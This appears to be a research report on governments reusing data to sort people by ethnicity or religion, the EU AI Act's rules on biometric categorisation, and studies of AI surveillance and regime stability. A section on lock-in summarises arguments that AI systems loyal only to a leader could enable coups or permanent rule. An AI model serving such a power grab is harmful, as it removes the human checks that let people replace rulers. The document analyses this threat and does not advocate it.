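More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape killings by Myanmar's army. From 2018, Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, jointly registered them, recording their photographs, fingerprints and family details, and gave each refugee a "smart card" for obtaining aid. Bangladesh then sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

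Human Rights Watch made the transfers widely known in June 2021. It interviewed 24 refugees, and nearly all said they hadn't been told before registering that Myanmar might get their data. One later noticed that the box agreeing to the transfer was ticked on his receipt, although he said no one had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

UNHCR rejected this account. It said that staff had asked refugees separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, and that people who refused still received aid. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how many of the 830,000 understood the question. Families who depended on the card for food probably did not feel free to refuse, whatever the wording of the form. UNHCR also acknowledged that it had not carried out a full assessment of the risks of sharing the data.

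Whether this counts as function creep depends on whose purpose one considers. Repatriation was part of the two governments' plan from the beginning, but most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed understood the purpose to be aid.

By 2021 Myanmar had reportedly cleared about 42,000 people to return, some 5% of the names. In April 2025 it said 180,000 were eligible. No large-scale return has taken place, and there is little public evidence that Myanmar has used the files to harm anyone in particular. The danger is that the army behind the 2017 killings, which has held complete power since its 2021 coup, now has a list of people it drove out, with their fingerprints, and Bangladesh cannot take it back.

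### Capture by a successor regime: Afghanistan

The United States and its allies spent years helping the Afghan government collect biometrics. Soldiers scanned irises and fingerprints with handheld devices to find insurgents. A payroll system for the army and police, meant partly to stop commanders from claiming wages for soldiers who did not exist, held about half a million records. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of the recruit's father and grandfather and the elders who had vouched for the recruit. When Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021, these systems became a possible way to identify people who had fought the Taliban.

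The fear was reasonable, but the published evidence supports only parts of it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Taliban captured biometric devices | US military sources told The Intercept so in August 2021 |
| Captured devices could contain usable records | In 2022 German researchers found data on 2,632 people on a US military device bought on eBay |
| The Taliban have checked people's biometrics | Passengers on buses stopped near Kunduz in 2016 reported fingerprint checks, and a former commander told Human Rights Watch about fingerprint and iris scans in detention after the takeover |
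| The Taliban have killed former officials and soldiers | The UN documented 218 such killings by June 2023 |
| The Taliban used the abandoned databases to find those victims | No public proof |

The US Defense Department said at the time that it had taken precautions, which it did not describe, and that the data was not at risk of misuse. The claim is plausible for the large American database, which is stored in the United States. It is much less convincing for the Afghan ministries' own systems, because their servers stayed in Kabul, as did some of the people who knew how to run them.

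Many victims were well known in their towns, so neighbours or captured paper files could also have identified them. To show that the databases mattered, an investigator would need query logs, a defector from the unit that ran the searches, or victims whom only a database could have exposed. The case is also weaker evidence about ethnicity than commentators sometimes assume, because the documented searches were for people who had worked for the old government. An Afghan identity record could still help to sort people by ethnic group.

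### Maharashtra: nationality on paper, religion in practice

Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, is developing an AI tool with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to identify suspected Bangladeshi migrants and Rohingya by their speech. The tool would analyse "accent, tone and word choices", and police would use it for a first screening before checking documents. The concern here is a shift in whom the tool targets, rather than the reuse of old data as in the Medicaid and Dutch cases. The state says it is looking for foreigners, but Maitra expects the tool to single out Bengali-speaking Muslims, many of them Indian citizens.

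Maitra gives the tool's current error rate as 60%, which would be worse than a coin toss if the tool chooses between two answers. The figure may really be the success rate, or it may refer to some narrower measure. On the more favorable reading, the tool would be right about 60% of Bangladeshis and 60% of Indians. If 50 of every 1,000 Bengali speakers whom police test are Bangladeshi, it would then flag 30 Bangladeshis and 380 Indians. If it were right about 90% of each group, it would still flag 95 Indians and 45 Bangladeshis.

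Maharashtra's chief minister promised to make the tool "foolproof" within six months. That deadline had passed by September 2026 at the latest, but in early December there was still no clear public evidence that police were using the tool or that any test had shown it had improved. More training data would not solve the main difficulty, because the same Bengali dialects are spoken on both sides of the border. Maitra adds that software repeats its mistakes, so a model that misjudges one worker from West Bengal will misjudge everyone with the same accent, whereas two human experts might disagree.

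Police do not reliably accept people's papers, which weakens any assurance from the state that papers, rather than software, will decide each case. India expelled more than 1,500 Muslims to Bangladesh between 7 May and 15 June 2025, according to figures from Bangladeshi border guards that Human Rights Watch published. Some were Indian citizens, although the Indian government described those it expelled as illegal immigrants. One migrant worker from West Bengal said that police in Mumbai had torn up his identity documents before officials flew him east and forced him over the border. India later let some of the citizens return.

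The tool did not cause these expulsions, which happened without it, but it could make expulsions easier to defend by giving an officer who already suspects Bengali-speaking Muslims a technical-looking reason to detain one. Outside checks are weak. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* notes that India's national AI guidelines propose no independent oversight of AI in law enforcement, and that a 2023 data law lets officials refuse information requests on privacy grounds.

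### Why nobody stopped the data earlier

The first collection was lawful in the American, Dutch and Bangladeshi cases, and at least one stated reason for it was ordinary. A health insurer needs addresses, and refugees need identity papers. A regulator who had checked only whether the original form was legal would have approved it. (The handheld scanners in Afghanistan are different, because soldiers always meant them for identifying enemies. Only the identity of the enemy changed.)

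Moving the data then took little effort. The Dutch administration only had to add one variable to a model, Bangladesh sent its list in six batches, and a file on millions of people fitted into a chat message. ICE is now reducing the effort further. In *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, Kimery (2026) reports that the agency is connecting its enforcement systems through a shared layer of data and software, and already has 12 AI applications in use. Once systems are connected this way, a new use of the data may not require a new transfer that an outsider could notice.

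The people in the files learned little or nothing in time to object. Even the American states that had supplied the Medicaid data did not know what had been done with it. In March 2026, in their *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), they asked the court to let them find out what health officials had shared and how DHS and its contractors had used it.

Better notice would help courts and journalists more than it would help the people concerned. A Rohingya family cannot go without food, and a parent with a sick child may not be able to go without Medicaid. Officials in several states told the court that immigrants had already begun to leave the programme or avoid treatment out of fear, and an honest warning would probably have the same effect.

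### Systems that kept to their purpose

These cases may prove little about how common function creep is, because journalists write about the benefit system that ruined families and ignore the thousands of databases that worked as intended. Some systems have kept to their original purpose despite pressure to expand. Northern Ireland has monitored workers' religious background since 1990 with no known misuse of this kind. Germany's motorway toll system photographs lorries, and the law allows the data to be used only for tolls. Police asked for access while they were hunting a driver who had fired at other vehicles for years. They did not get it, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught the man in 2013.

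Two German COVID-19 apps are well suited to comparison because they served similar purposes in the same country at the same time. The Luca app stored encrypted records of who had visited a restaurant or bar, which health offices could have unlocked to trace infections. In late 2021, police in Mainz obtained such data through the health office to find witnesses to a fatal fall, and contacted 21 people, although the law forbade this use. The Corona-Warn-App stored contacts on users' own phones under changing codes, so there was no central list of names for the police to request. The law was similar for both apps, which suggests that their design explains much of the difference in outcome.

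These cases don't establish how often data collected for one purpose is later used to sort people for another. That rate would be the number of systems repurposed this way divided by the number that could have been, and neither number is available. Nobody has a list of all the government databases that could reveal ethnicity or religion, and it is unclear what counts as one system. Medicaid could count as one or as more than fifty, since each state runs its own programme.

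It is hard to estimate how many systems have been repurposed to sort people, because many cases stay secret. The public learned that ICE had given Medicaid data to Palantir only because 22 states were already suing. If 2% of systems are known to have been repurposed and outsiders discover half of all cases, the true share is 4%. If they discover one in twenty, it is 40%. Discovery also depends on courts and a free press, so the countries where the risk is greatest may well have the fewest known cases.

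Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as function creep. Chhabria held that federal law had already entitled DHS to some of the Medicaid data, so under a strict legal definition that part might not qualify. Data with no history of misuse can still be misused in the future. A survey in 1939 would have found no misuse of the Dutch population registers, which the German occupiers later used to identify Jews.

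## Legal analysis: what the EU's ban and its high-risk list cover

The Dutch tax administration broke data protection rules on the use of nationality data. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for the software itself. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which the Act allows if the provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed) and the deployer (whoever uses it) meet certain duties. A government agency can be both provider and deployer. A use on neither list carries few duties under the Act, though other laws still apply.

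Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for the high-risk systems on Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

### What Article 5(1)(g) bans

Article 5(1)(g) deals with software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or philosophy, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* divides the ban into five conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

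1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It relies on their biometric data.
5. It deduces or infers one of the listed traits.

The second condition excludes a feature that is a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that shows online shoppers a product on their own face, so it makes little difference to a police force.

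The fourth condition matters much more. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. That covers faces, voices, gait and typing rhythm, but not names, addresses or shopping records. Clothes are not covered either, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude scarves, hats and crosses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, however, give inferring religion from tattoos as an example of a banned practice. The ban therefore covers a camera system that labels someone Christian because of a cross tattooed on their neck, but not one that does so because of a cross on a chain. Software that detects headscarves would also be easier to build than software that infers religion from faces, and probably more accurate.

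The third condition leaves out estimates for a whole group, such as the ethnic makeup of a crowd. It is unclear how this applies to software that labels each face, adds up the labels and then deletes them. The totals themselves can be dangerous if the area is small enough, as the block-by-block maps of Japanese Americans were in 1942.

The first condition limits the ban to systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU. A European company could apparently still sell a race classifier to a foreign police force, and civil liberties groups criticised the Act for allowing this. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so it would not have stopped a study like the one on students' faces in Dalian.

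#### The exceptions for datasets and for the police

The ban exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This text is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The first exception is useful to a developer who has to label training photographs to check whether they include enough dark-skinned people.

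The second exception is badly drafted. It could be read broadly, to let police categorise anyone's biometric data by race, even live on the street, or narrowly, to let them sort only datasets they already hold lawfully. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the narrow reading from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, whose examples include labelling images of child abuse by age, hair colour or tattoos to identify victims. Recital 30 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, also refers to sorting datasets. The narrow reading is more convincing, because the broad one would exempt the police from a ban that matters most when it applies to them.

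Even the narrow reading leaves a sizeable gap. Video of a demonstration could count as a lawfully acquired dataset, and searching it for faces of one race could count as filtering. Article 5(1)(g) might then not prohibit the search, though the police would still need to justify it under data protection law.

### What high-risk listing requires

Point 1(b) of Annex III covers biometric categorisation by sensitive traits where Article 5 does not ban it. Other points cover particular purposes, whatever data the system uses: decisions on public benefits (point 5(a)), some kinds of police profiling (point 6) and the examination of asylum applications (point 7(c)), among others. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add to it under conditions the Act sets.

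The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, state its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For most uses on Annex III, providers check their own compliance. Biometric systems need an outside check unless the provider follows official technical standards. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the regulator does that check.

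The deployer must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and generally tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The deployer will have to send the results to the regulator, but the Act does not require it to wait for approval. Someone affected by a decision can complain to the regulator and, in most cases, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

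Providers are exempt from these duties if their system does only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human decision. The exemption does not apply to profiling, so it should rarely cover a system that predicts people's ethnicity. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid the duties either, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change.

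### "Race" and "racial or ethnic origin"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, protects data on "racial or ethnic origin". Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act names only "race". If the two expressions mean different things, software that infers ethnic origin from a face might be legal.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans do not settle this. They describe inferring a person's race from their voice as a banned practice, but they treat as lawful a system that analyses crime victims' DNA to find their origin. They also list ethnicity among the traits that a system may estimate for a group.

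The 2026 draft on high-risk systems is much clearer. In section 3.1.3, the European Commission starts from the GDPR's list of sensitive traits, removes those covered by the ban in Article 5(1)(g), and concludes that point 1(b) mainly covers ethnic origin, genetic data and health data. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a set of airport cameras that infer travellers' ethnic origin from gait or facial data. The airport could use these categories for passenger profiles or to "support targeted operational measures". On this reading, an airport can sort passengers by ethnic origin if it meets the duties for high-risk systems and breaks no other law.

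The drafting history supports the Commission. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on biometric categorisation by "ethnicity". In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it for all "sensitive or protected" traits. The legislators did not adopt this broader wording, and the final Act has a closed list that includes "race". A provider facing a large fine could reasonably argue that a court should not add to the list.

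The opposing argument is that software that sorts faces into Roma and non-Roma works by what the European Court of Human Rights would call race, whatever the operator calls the result, because a camera can measure the shape of a face but not a shared culture. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the court associated race with physical features such as skin colour and the shape of the face, and ethnicity with a shared language, religion and culture. It also held that the two concepts overlap.

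The second argument is better on substance. If the Commission's reading holds, a supplier could rename the categories "Black" and "Asian" as "West African origin" and "East Asian origin" and move the same program from the banned list to the permitted one. The draft's section on biometric categorisation contains no test for distinguishing race from ethnic origin.

The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow the guidelines.

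### What data protection law adds

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special category data, with ten exceptions. One is the person's explicit consent. Another covers processing that a national or EU law allows for reasons of substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate and protects people's rights.

A separate directive allows the police to process data on ethnicity, religion and other sensitive traits only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and normally only where a law authorises it. Article 11(3) bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of these traits.

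These rules cover far more than biometrics. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European data protection authorities accept that an inference about a sensitive trait can itself be special category data. In a case concerning Meta, the Court of Justice applied Article 9 to processing that reveals such a trait, whether or not the information is correct. So if a ministry's model wrongly labels a Sunni as Shia, the label gets the same protection as a correct one.

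Data protection law therefore covers much of what the AI Act leaves out on names, addresses and behaviour, but its exceptions weaken it. A parliament that wants to record residents' religion can pass a law declaring the record a substantial public interest. Courts can strike the law down as disproportionate, but only if somebody brings a case, and officials may have collected the data by then. The AI Act's ban is firmer because it has no exception for consent and national laws cannot create exceptions to it.

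### National security and the closed part of the register

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is an intelligence service or a private contractor. The GDPR does not cover national security either, so the remaining legal limits on these systems come mainly from national constitutions and human rights treaties.

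The word "exclusively" limits the national security exemption. If an intelligence service shares its face classifier with detectives, the detectives' use comes under the Act. The Act also covers law enforcement, which it defines to include preventing threats to "public security", but nobody has drawn a precise line between public and national security. The government is the first to decide which one is at stake. China's government describes its surveillance of Uyghurs as counter-terrorism, and a European government that wanted to watch a minority could say the same. A court might reject that claim, but only if it learned about the system.

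The registration rules make that less likely. Most high-risk systems go into an EU database that anyone can search. But Article 49(4) puts biometric, policing and migration systems in a non-public section when police, migration, asylum or border authorities use them, and only the Commission and certain national regulators can read that section. These entries also omit the description of what data the system uses and how it works, and the summary of the deployer's fundamental rights assessment.

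Police have a fair argument for keeping the details of a system secret, because a smuggler who knew which travel patterns raised an alarm could avoid them. That argument does not justify hiding the system's existence, since knowing that a force owns an ethnicity classifier would not help a burglar. Members of the ethnic group also cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. They would have to rely on leaks and tenders, which is how outsiders found out about Uyghur alarms in China.

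### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU postponed them in a regulation published that July. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and checks, which had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected.

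The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In October 2026 they published the first relevant standard, on how providers manage quality, but the others were still unfinished. Without standards, the provider of a biometric system cannot choose to check its own system and needs an outside body, which may not exist yet. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for a government's own systems, since an agency can list its model's inputs and assess the effect on people's rights without them.

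If the Commission's draft is right, a camera system that infers ethnic origin is not banned, and the delay means it will also have no high-risk duties for 16 months longer than planned. Systems already in government use may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

The amendment also lets more organizations process sensitive data to check AI for bias. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI. A city that buys a tool for ranking permit applications can now use applicants' ethnicity to test whether the tool treats some groups worse. The legislators cite eligibility and risk-scoring tools for permits as an example of AI whose bias can keep people from public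 services.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and Article 4a sets further conditions. The organisation may use the data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the test. It has to replace names with codes or use similar protections, limit who can see the data, and record why it needed them. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

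The equality argument for using such data is strong, and these conditions are stricter than those that applied to most of the data in the function creep cases. The deletion condition is probably the weakest in practice, because a deployer that retrains its model every few months can always say that it has another bias check to do. A lot therefore depends on the retention period it sets. Article 4a also allows the newly included organisations to test for bias but does not require them to.

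### Five systems under the Act

The table below classifies hypothetical systems using the Act's text and the Commission's published interpretations of it, and assumes the high-risk duties already apply.

| System | Status | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| **Face classifier:** street cameras label each passer-by's race and alert the police | Banned | Article 5(1)(g) |
| **Name classifier:** a ministry predicts every resident's religion from names, to plan local services | Outside | No biometric data and no purpose on Annex III |
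| **Dialect tool:** an asylum office infers an applicant's region of origin from speech, to check their account | High-risk | Annex III, point 7(c) |
| **Benefits score:** a welfare agency decides whose payments to stop, using postcode, birthplace and language | High-risk | Annex III, point 5(a) |
| **Linked register:** officials join the population register to school records that list religion | Outside | No inference, so no "AI system" under Article 3(1) |

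The face classifier is the clearest case, but its status depends on two unsettled readings. It would be lawful under the Act if a court accepted the broad reading of the police exception. It would be high-risk if the cameras labelled people by "ethnic origin" and the Commission's draft is right.

The name classifier would be high-risk if police used it to profile suspects in an investigation. Article 5(1)(d) would ban it if they used it to predict, from profiling alone, who would commit crimes. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states. A deployer who gives the system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, which should cover some function creep. But if the ministry ran the model once and sent the police a spreadsheet of names and predicted religions, the police would arguably not be using an AI system. Data protection law would still apply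 to the spreadsheet.

A simpler version of the name classifier might not fall under the Act at all. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a list of typical Muslim surnames that an official wrote would probably not count as AI. The same is true of many of the "if a, then b" rules in Xinjiang's police app.

Germany's dialect recognition tool, DIAS, would presumably fall under point 7(c) of the high-risk list. Listing would help because the provider would have to state the tool's accuracy and the office using it would have to train the staff who oversee it. The tool would be banned if it were meant to detect an applicant's race from their voice.

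The benefits score could also be banned as social scoring under Article 5(1)(c). This provision covers classifying people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated context. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin or skin colour. The invented agency behind the benefits score uses proxies instead. It would argue that a postcode is relevant because it helps show whether people really live together, and a court would have to decide whether that was the true reason.

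The linked register contains no AI, so the Act does not cover it, however much damage it could do. If the officials used an AI program to match the records, and the result was used in benefit decisions, the European Commission would assess the whole arrangement as one system and classify it as high-risk. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by splitting one into parts that look harmless.

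Only the two systems outside the Act would give a government a list of a minority's members by name. The dialect tool and the benefits score are used only on people who apply for something.

### Is high-risk listing enough?

The European Commission's main argument for regulating such systems is that people harmed by AI often cannot find out what happened to them. Its public overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of a benefit applicant who cannot tell whether the system treated them unfairly. To address this, the Act requires documentation, logs and oversight for systems on the high-risk list, and gives the people affected a right to an explanation.

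In the Dutch childcare case, the high-risk rules would have required the provider to document the risk model's inputs, including citizenship, and examine the data for bias. A regulator with those documents could have objected in 2013 instead of 2020. The rules would have done less about the repayment demands, which came from a harsh reading of benefits law. The administration was already breaking data protection law, so new duties would have helped only if it had obeyed them or someone had checked that it did.

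Listing also keeps useful systems legal. One of the Commission's examples is a medical tool that analyses how patients walk to detect early signs of disease. It infers a sensitive trait from biometric data, so a ban on all such inference would stop doctors from using it. If the ban also covered names, it would stop researchers who study discrimination from using names to estimate ethnicity.

Critics of overregulation also object to the cost of compliance. In 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years, and legislators have since accepted part of their complaint. A small company cannot easily comply with standards that have not been written. This is a good argument against a long or vague list, but a weak one against a narrow ban on ethnic classification by the state, because few companies would lose a legitimate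 product.

#### Does the list license what it contains?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, campaigned for a full ban on biometric categorisation by sensitive traits. Under Recital 63, classifying such a system as high-risk does not make it lawful under other rules, though one objection to listing these systems instead of banning them is that it makes them look acceptable. Point 1 of Annex III applies only where other law permits the use. An airport that sorted travellers by ethnic origin would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and would probably struggle to find one.

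The objection is stronger in practice. An official who reads the airport example learns which forms to fill in, and may never ask the data protection lawyers whether the cameras should exist. In the draft, the European Commission explains that the duties that come with listing are meant to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended" and that providers reduce the risks to people's rights. Accuracy is most of what a patient needs from a cancer test, but it doesn't protect Roma from a camera that looks for them, because a more accurate camera finds more of them.

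#### Who checks the state?

The duties are designed for a provider, a deployer and a regulator with somewhat different interests. When an agency builds its own tool, it is both provider and deployer. It defines the system's purpose, assesses the effect on rights and registers the system in a database that the public cannot read. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum fine for breaking a ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a ministry has no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

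The Act provides an outside check. For policing, migration and border systems, the regulator must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, and the Dutch authority has already fined its own government. The Commission can also take a member state to the Court of Justice. These are serious protections against a careless government, but a hostile one could appoint a loyal regulator, cut the regulator's budget or claim the national security exemption. EDRi criticised the final Act particularly for that exemption and for its lighter rules for police and migration authorities, and the text of the Act supports both criticisms.

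#### A ban on inputs or on outputs

The strongest objection to the Act is that it does not cover inference without biometrics, and widening the existing biometric ban would not fix this. In 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait and voices. Their proposal on ethnicity and the Parliament's 2023 proposal also covered only systems that use biometric data. None of these proposals would have covered the hypothetical ministry that predicts religion from names, although names can identify members of some groups with recall above 90%.

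A better rule would keep inferred ethnicity or religion out of official records on named people, whatever data the inference came from. It could still allow bias checks under Article 4a, because the data used for them must be kept separate and only temporarily. The GDPR already partly takes this approach, but it lets national law make exceptions.

High-risk listing seems about right for the dialect tool and the benefits score. The state has to decide asylum claims and pay benefits, so it makes sense to require it to do so carefully. Listing is not enough for a system whose purpose is to tell officials which ethnic group somebody belongs to. At a minimum, Article 5(1)(g) should include "racial or ethnic origin", as the GDPR does. This small change to the text would ban the airport cameras, which a government may now use if it meets the high-risk requirements.

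### The Council of Europe, India and China

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention requires governments to respect equality and to give people remedies when AI violates their rights. It does not ban any particular system, although governments must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

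India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives the executive much more freedom. The central government can exempt any state body from the law by issuing a notice, on grounds that include the security of the state and public order. The law also has no special category for sensitive data, so a person's caste or religion gets the same protection as their phone number. If the government exempted the Maharashtra police, the law would not govern how their dialect tool processed a recording.

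China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies and treats biometric data and religious belief as sensitive. An early draft also listed race and ethnicity, but the final law does not. State bodies do not need consent to process data when their legal duties require it, and they do not have to inform people if doing so would impede those duties. A Chinese company that secretly recorded its customers' religion would probably break this law, but a police force that did the same could cite its duty to maintain public security.

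## Theory and statistics: can such systems keep a regime in power?

Legal limits on classification depend on courts and regulators that can enforce them, and ultimately on voters who can replace a government that ignores them. Some writers fear that AI could make a government so secure that nobody could ever replace it. Ethnic or religious classification might contribute to this regime lock-in, but there is much better evidence on surveillance in general.

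### The argument for lock-in

The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers fall when they fail to notice opposition in time, or when their soldiers, police and officials refuse orders.
2. AI lets a ruler notice opposition earlier.
3. AI can do some of the work of soldiers, police and officials, and does not refuse orders.
4. Ethnic or religious labels let a ruler exclude or punish a minority cheaply while rewarding everyone else.
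5. Nothing else, such as the ruler's death, a lost war or bankruptcy, brings the regime down.

The first four premises support only the conclusion that a regime would last longer. Without the fifth, it would still fall eventually.

In a chapter on "the totalitarian threat", which he summarised on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. But, he says, a state that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about them, or it will fall behind. He therefore thinks the greatest dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards a world government, which would have no outside rivals.

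On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes this as a 5% chance of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than Caplan made. The article rates the risk as much lower, and a later version puts it below 1%. These figures are judgements, not estimates from data.

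Advanced AI might solve the problem of succession. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems as capable as people could preserve an institution's goals for a very long time. Software does not age, and its operators can keep exact copies in many places and check them against one another for changes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about seizing power, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and warn that a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Neither argument depends on ethnic classification.

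### How rulers lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68% of them, and popular uprisings 11%. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) also lists palace coups, the breakdown of a ruler's coalition, and mass protest among the main threats.

These figures support the premise that rulers depend on their agents. But they also suggest that a system for sorting ordinary residents would miss the people most likely to remove a dictator, since it would not reveal which general was plotting. (Many coups replace the leader and keep the regime, so they matter somewhat less for lock-in than Svolik's figures suggest.)

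Rulers have long used ethnicity to choose officers they expect to be loyal. They rarely need a model for this, because they can look up an officer's background. But Kristen Harkness found that when African leaders tried to build armies from their own ethnic group after independence, officers who stood to lose their positions often responded with coups.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

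The best evidence that AI helps a government control protest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They studied China's prefectures, which have about four million residents on average. They used news reports to count 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

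Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or very roughly 0.7 more contracts for every 18 extra events. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

Unrest and purchases might still have had a common cause, such as a local economic boom. Beraja and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only unrest they could predict from the weather, for example from thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

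#### Did the purchases reduce later unrest?

Comparing prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy it where unrest is common. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places where police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

If AI helps police to contain unrest, *c* should be negative. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

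Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments. But the estimate is imprecise. With all the control variables, the 95% confidence interval covers reductions from about 2% to about 54%. The police also chose where to buy AI, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result.

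The study also does not show a large fall in total unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, compared with an average of 2.4. That figure could understate the benefit to police, since they buy AI where they have more trouble. Local unrest is also much less serious than a threat to the Communist Party's rule, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not credit AI with most of China's political stability.

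Their study is even weaker evidence on ethnic classification. It counts facial recognition contracts regardless of whether the software labels Uyghurs. It also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang.

#### Gains to companies, and exports

Government purchases also helped the companies. After a company won its first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The likelihood that the company would start exporting tripled, though exports were rare, with only 176 deals found among 7,837 companies. The researchers call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases lead to better AI.

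In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the importing countries' political institutions. The software may not have caused the decline, since a government already becoming more repressive would have more reason to buy it.

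### Surveillance, arrests and welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) examined an older Chinese system, the Golden Shield. It links police population databases with internet monitoring tools and with identity card scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations. Later phases added street cameras.

Xu starts from a dictator's choice between arresting the most determined opponents and spending on public services to keep moderate critics from joining them. Arrests are cheaper, but only if the police know whom to arrest. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less spending on public services.

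To test this, Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that had completed parts of the system with changes in counties that had not:

| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|---:|
| Public security spending | First | +3.6% to +11.6% |
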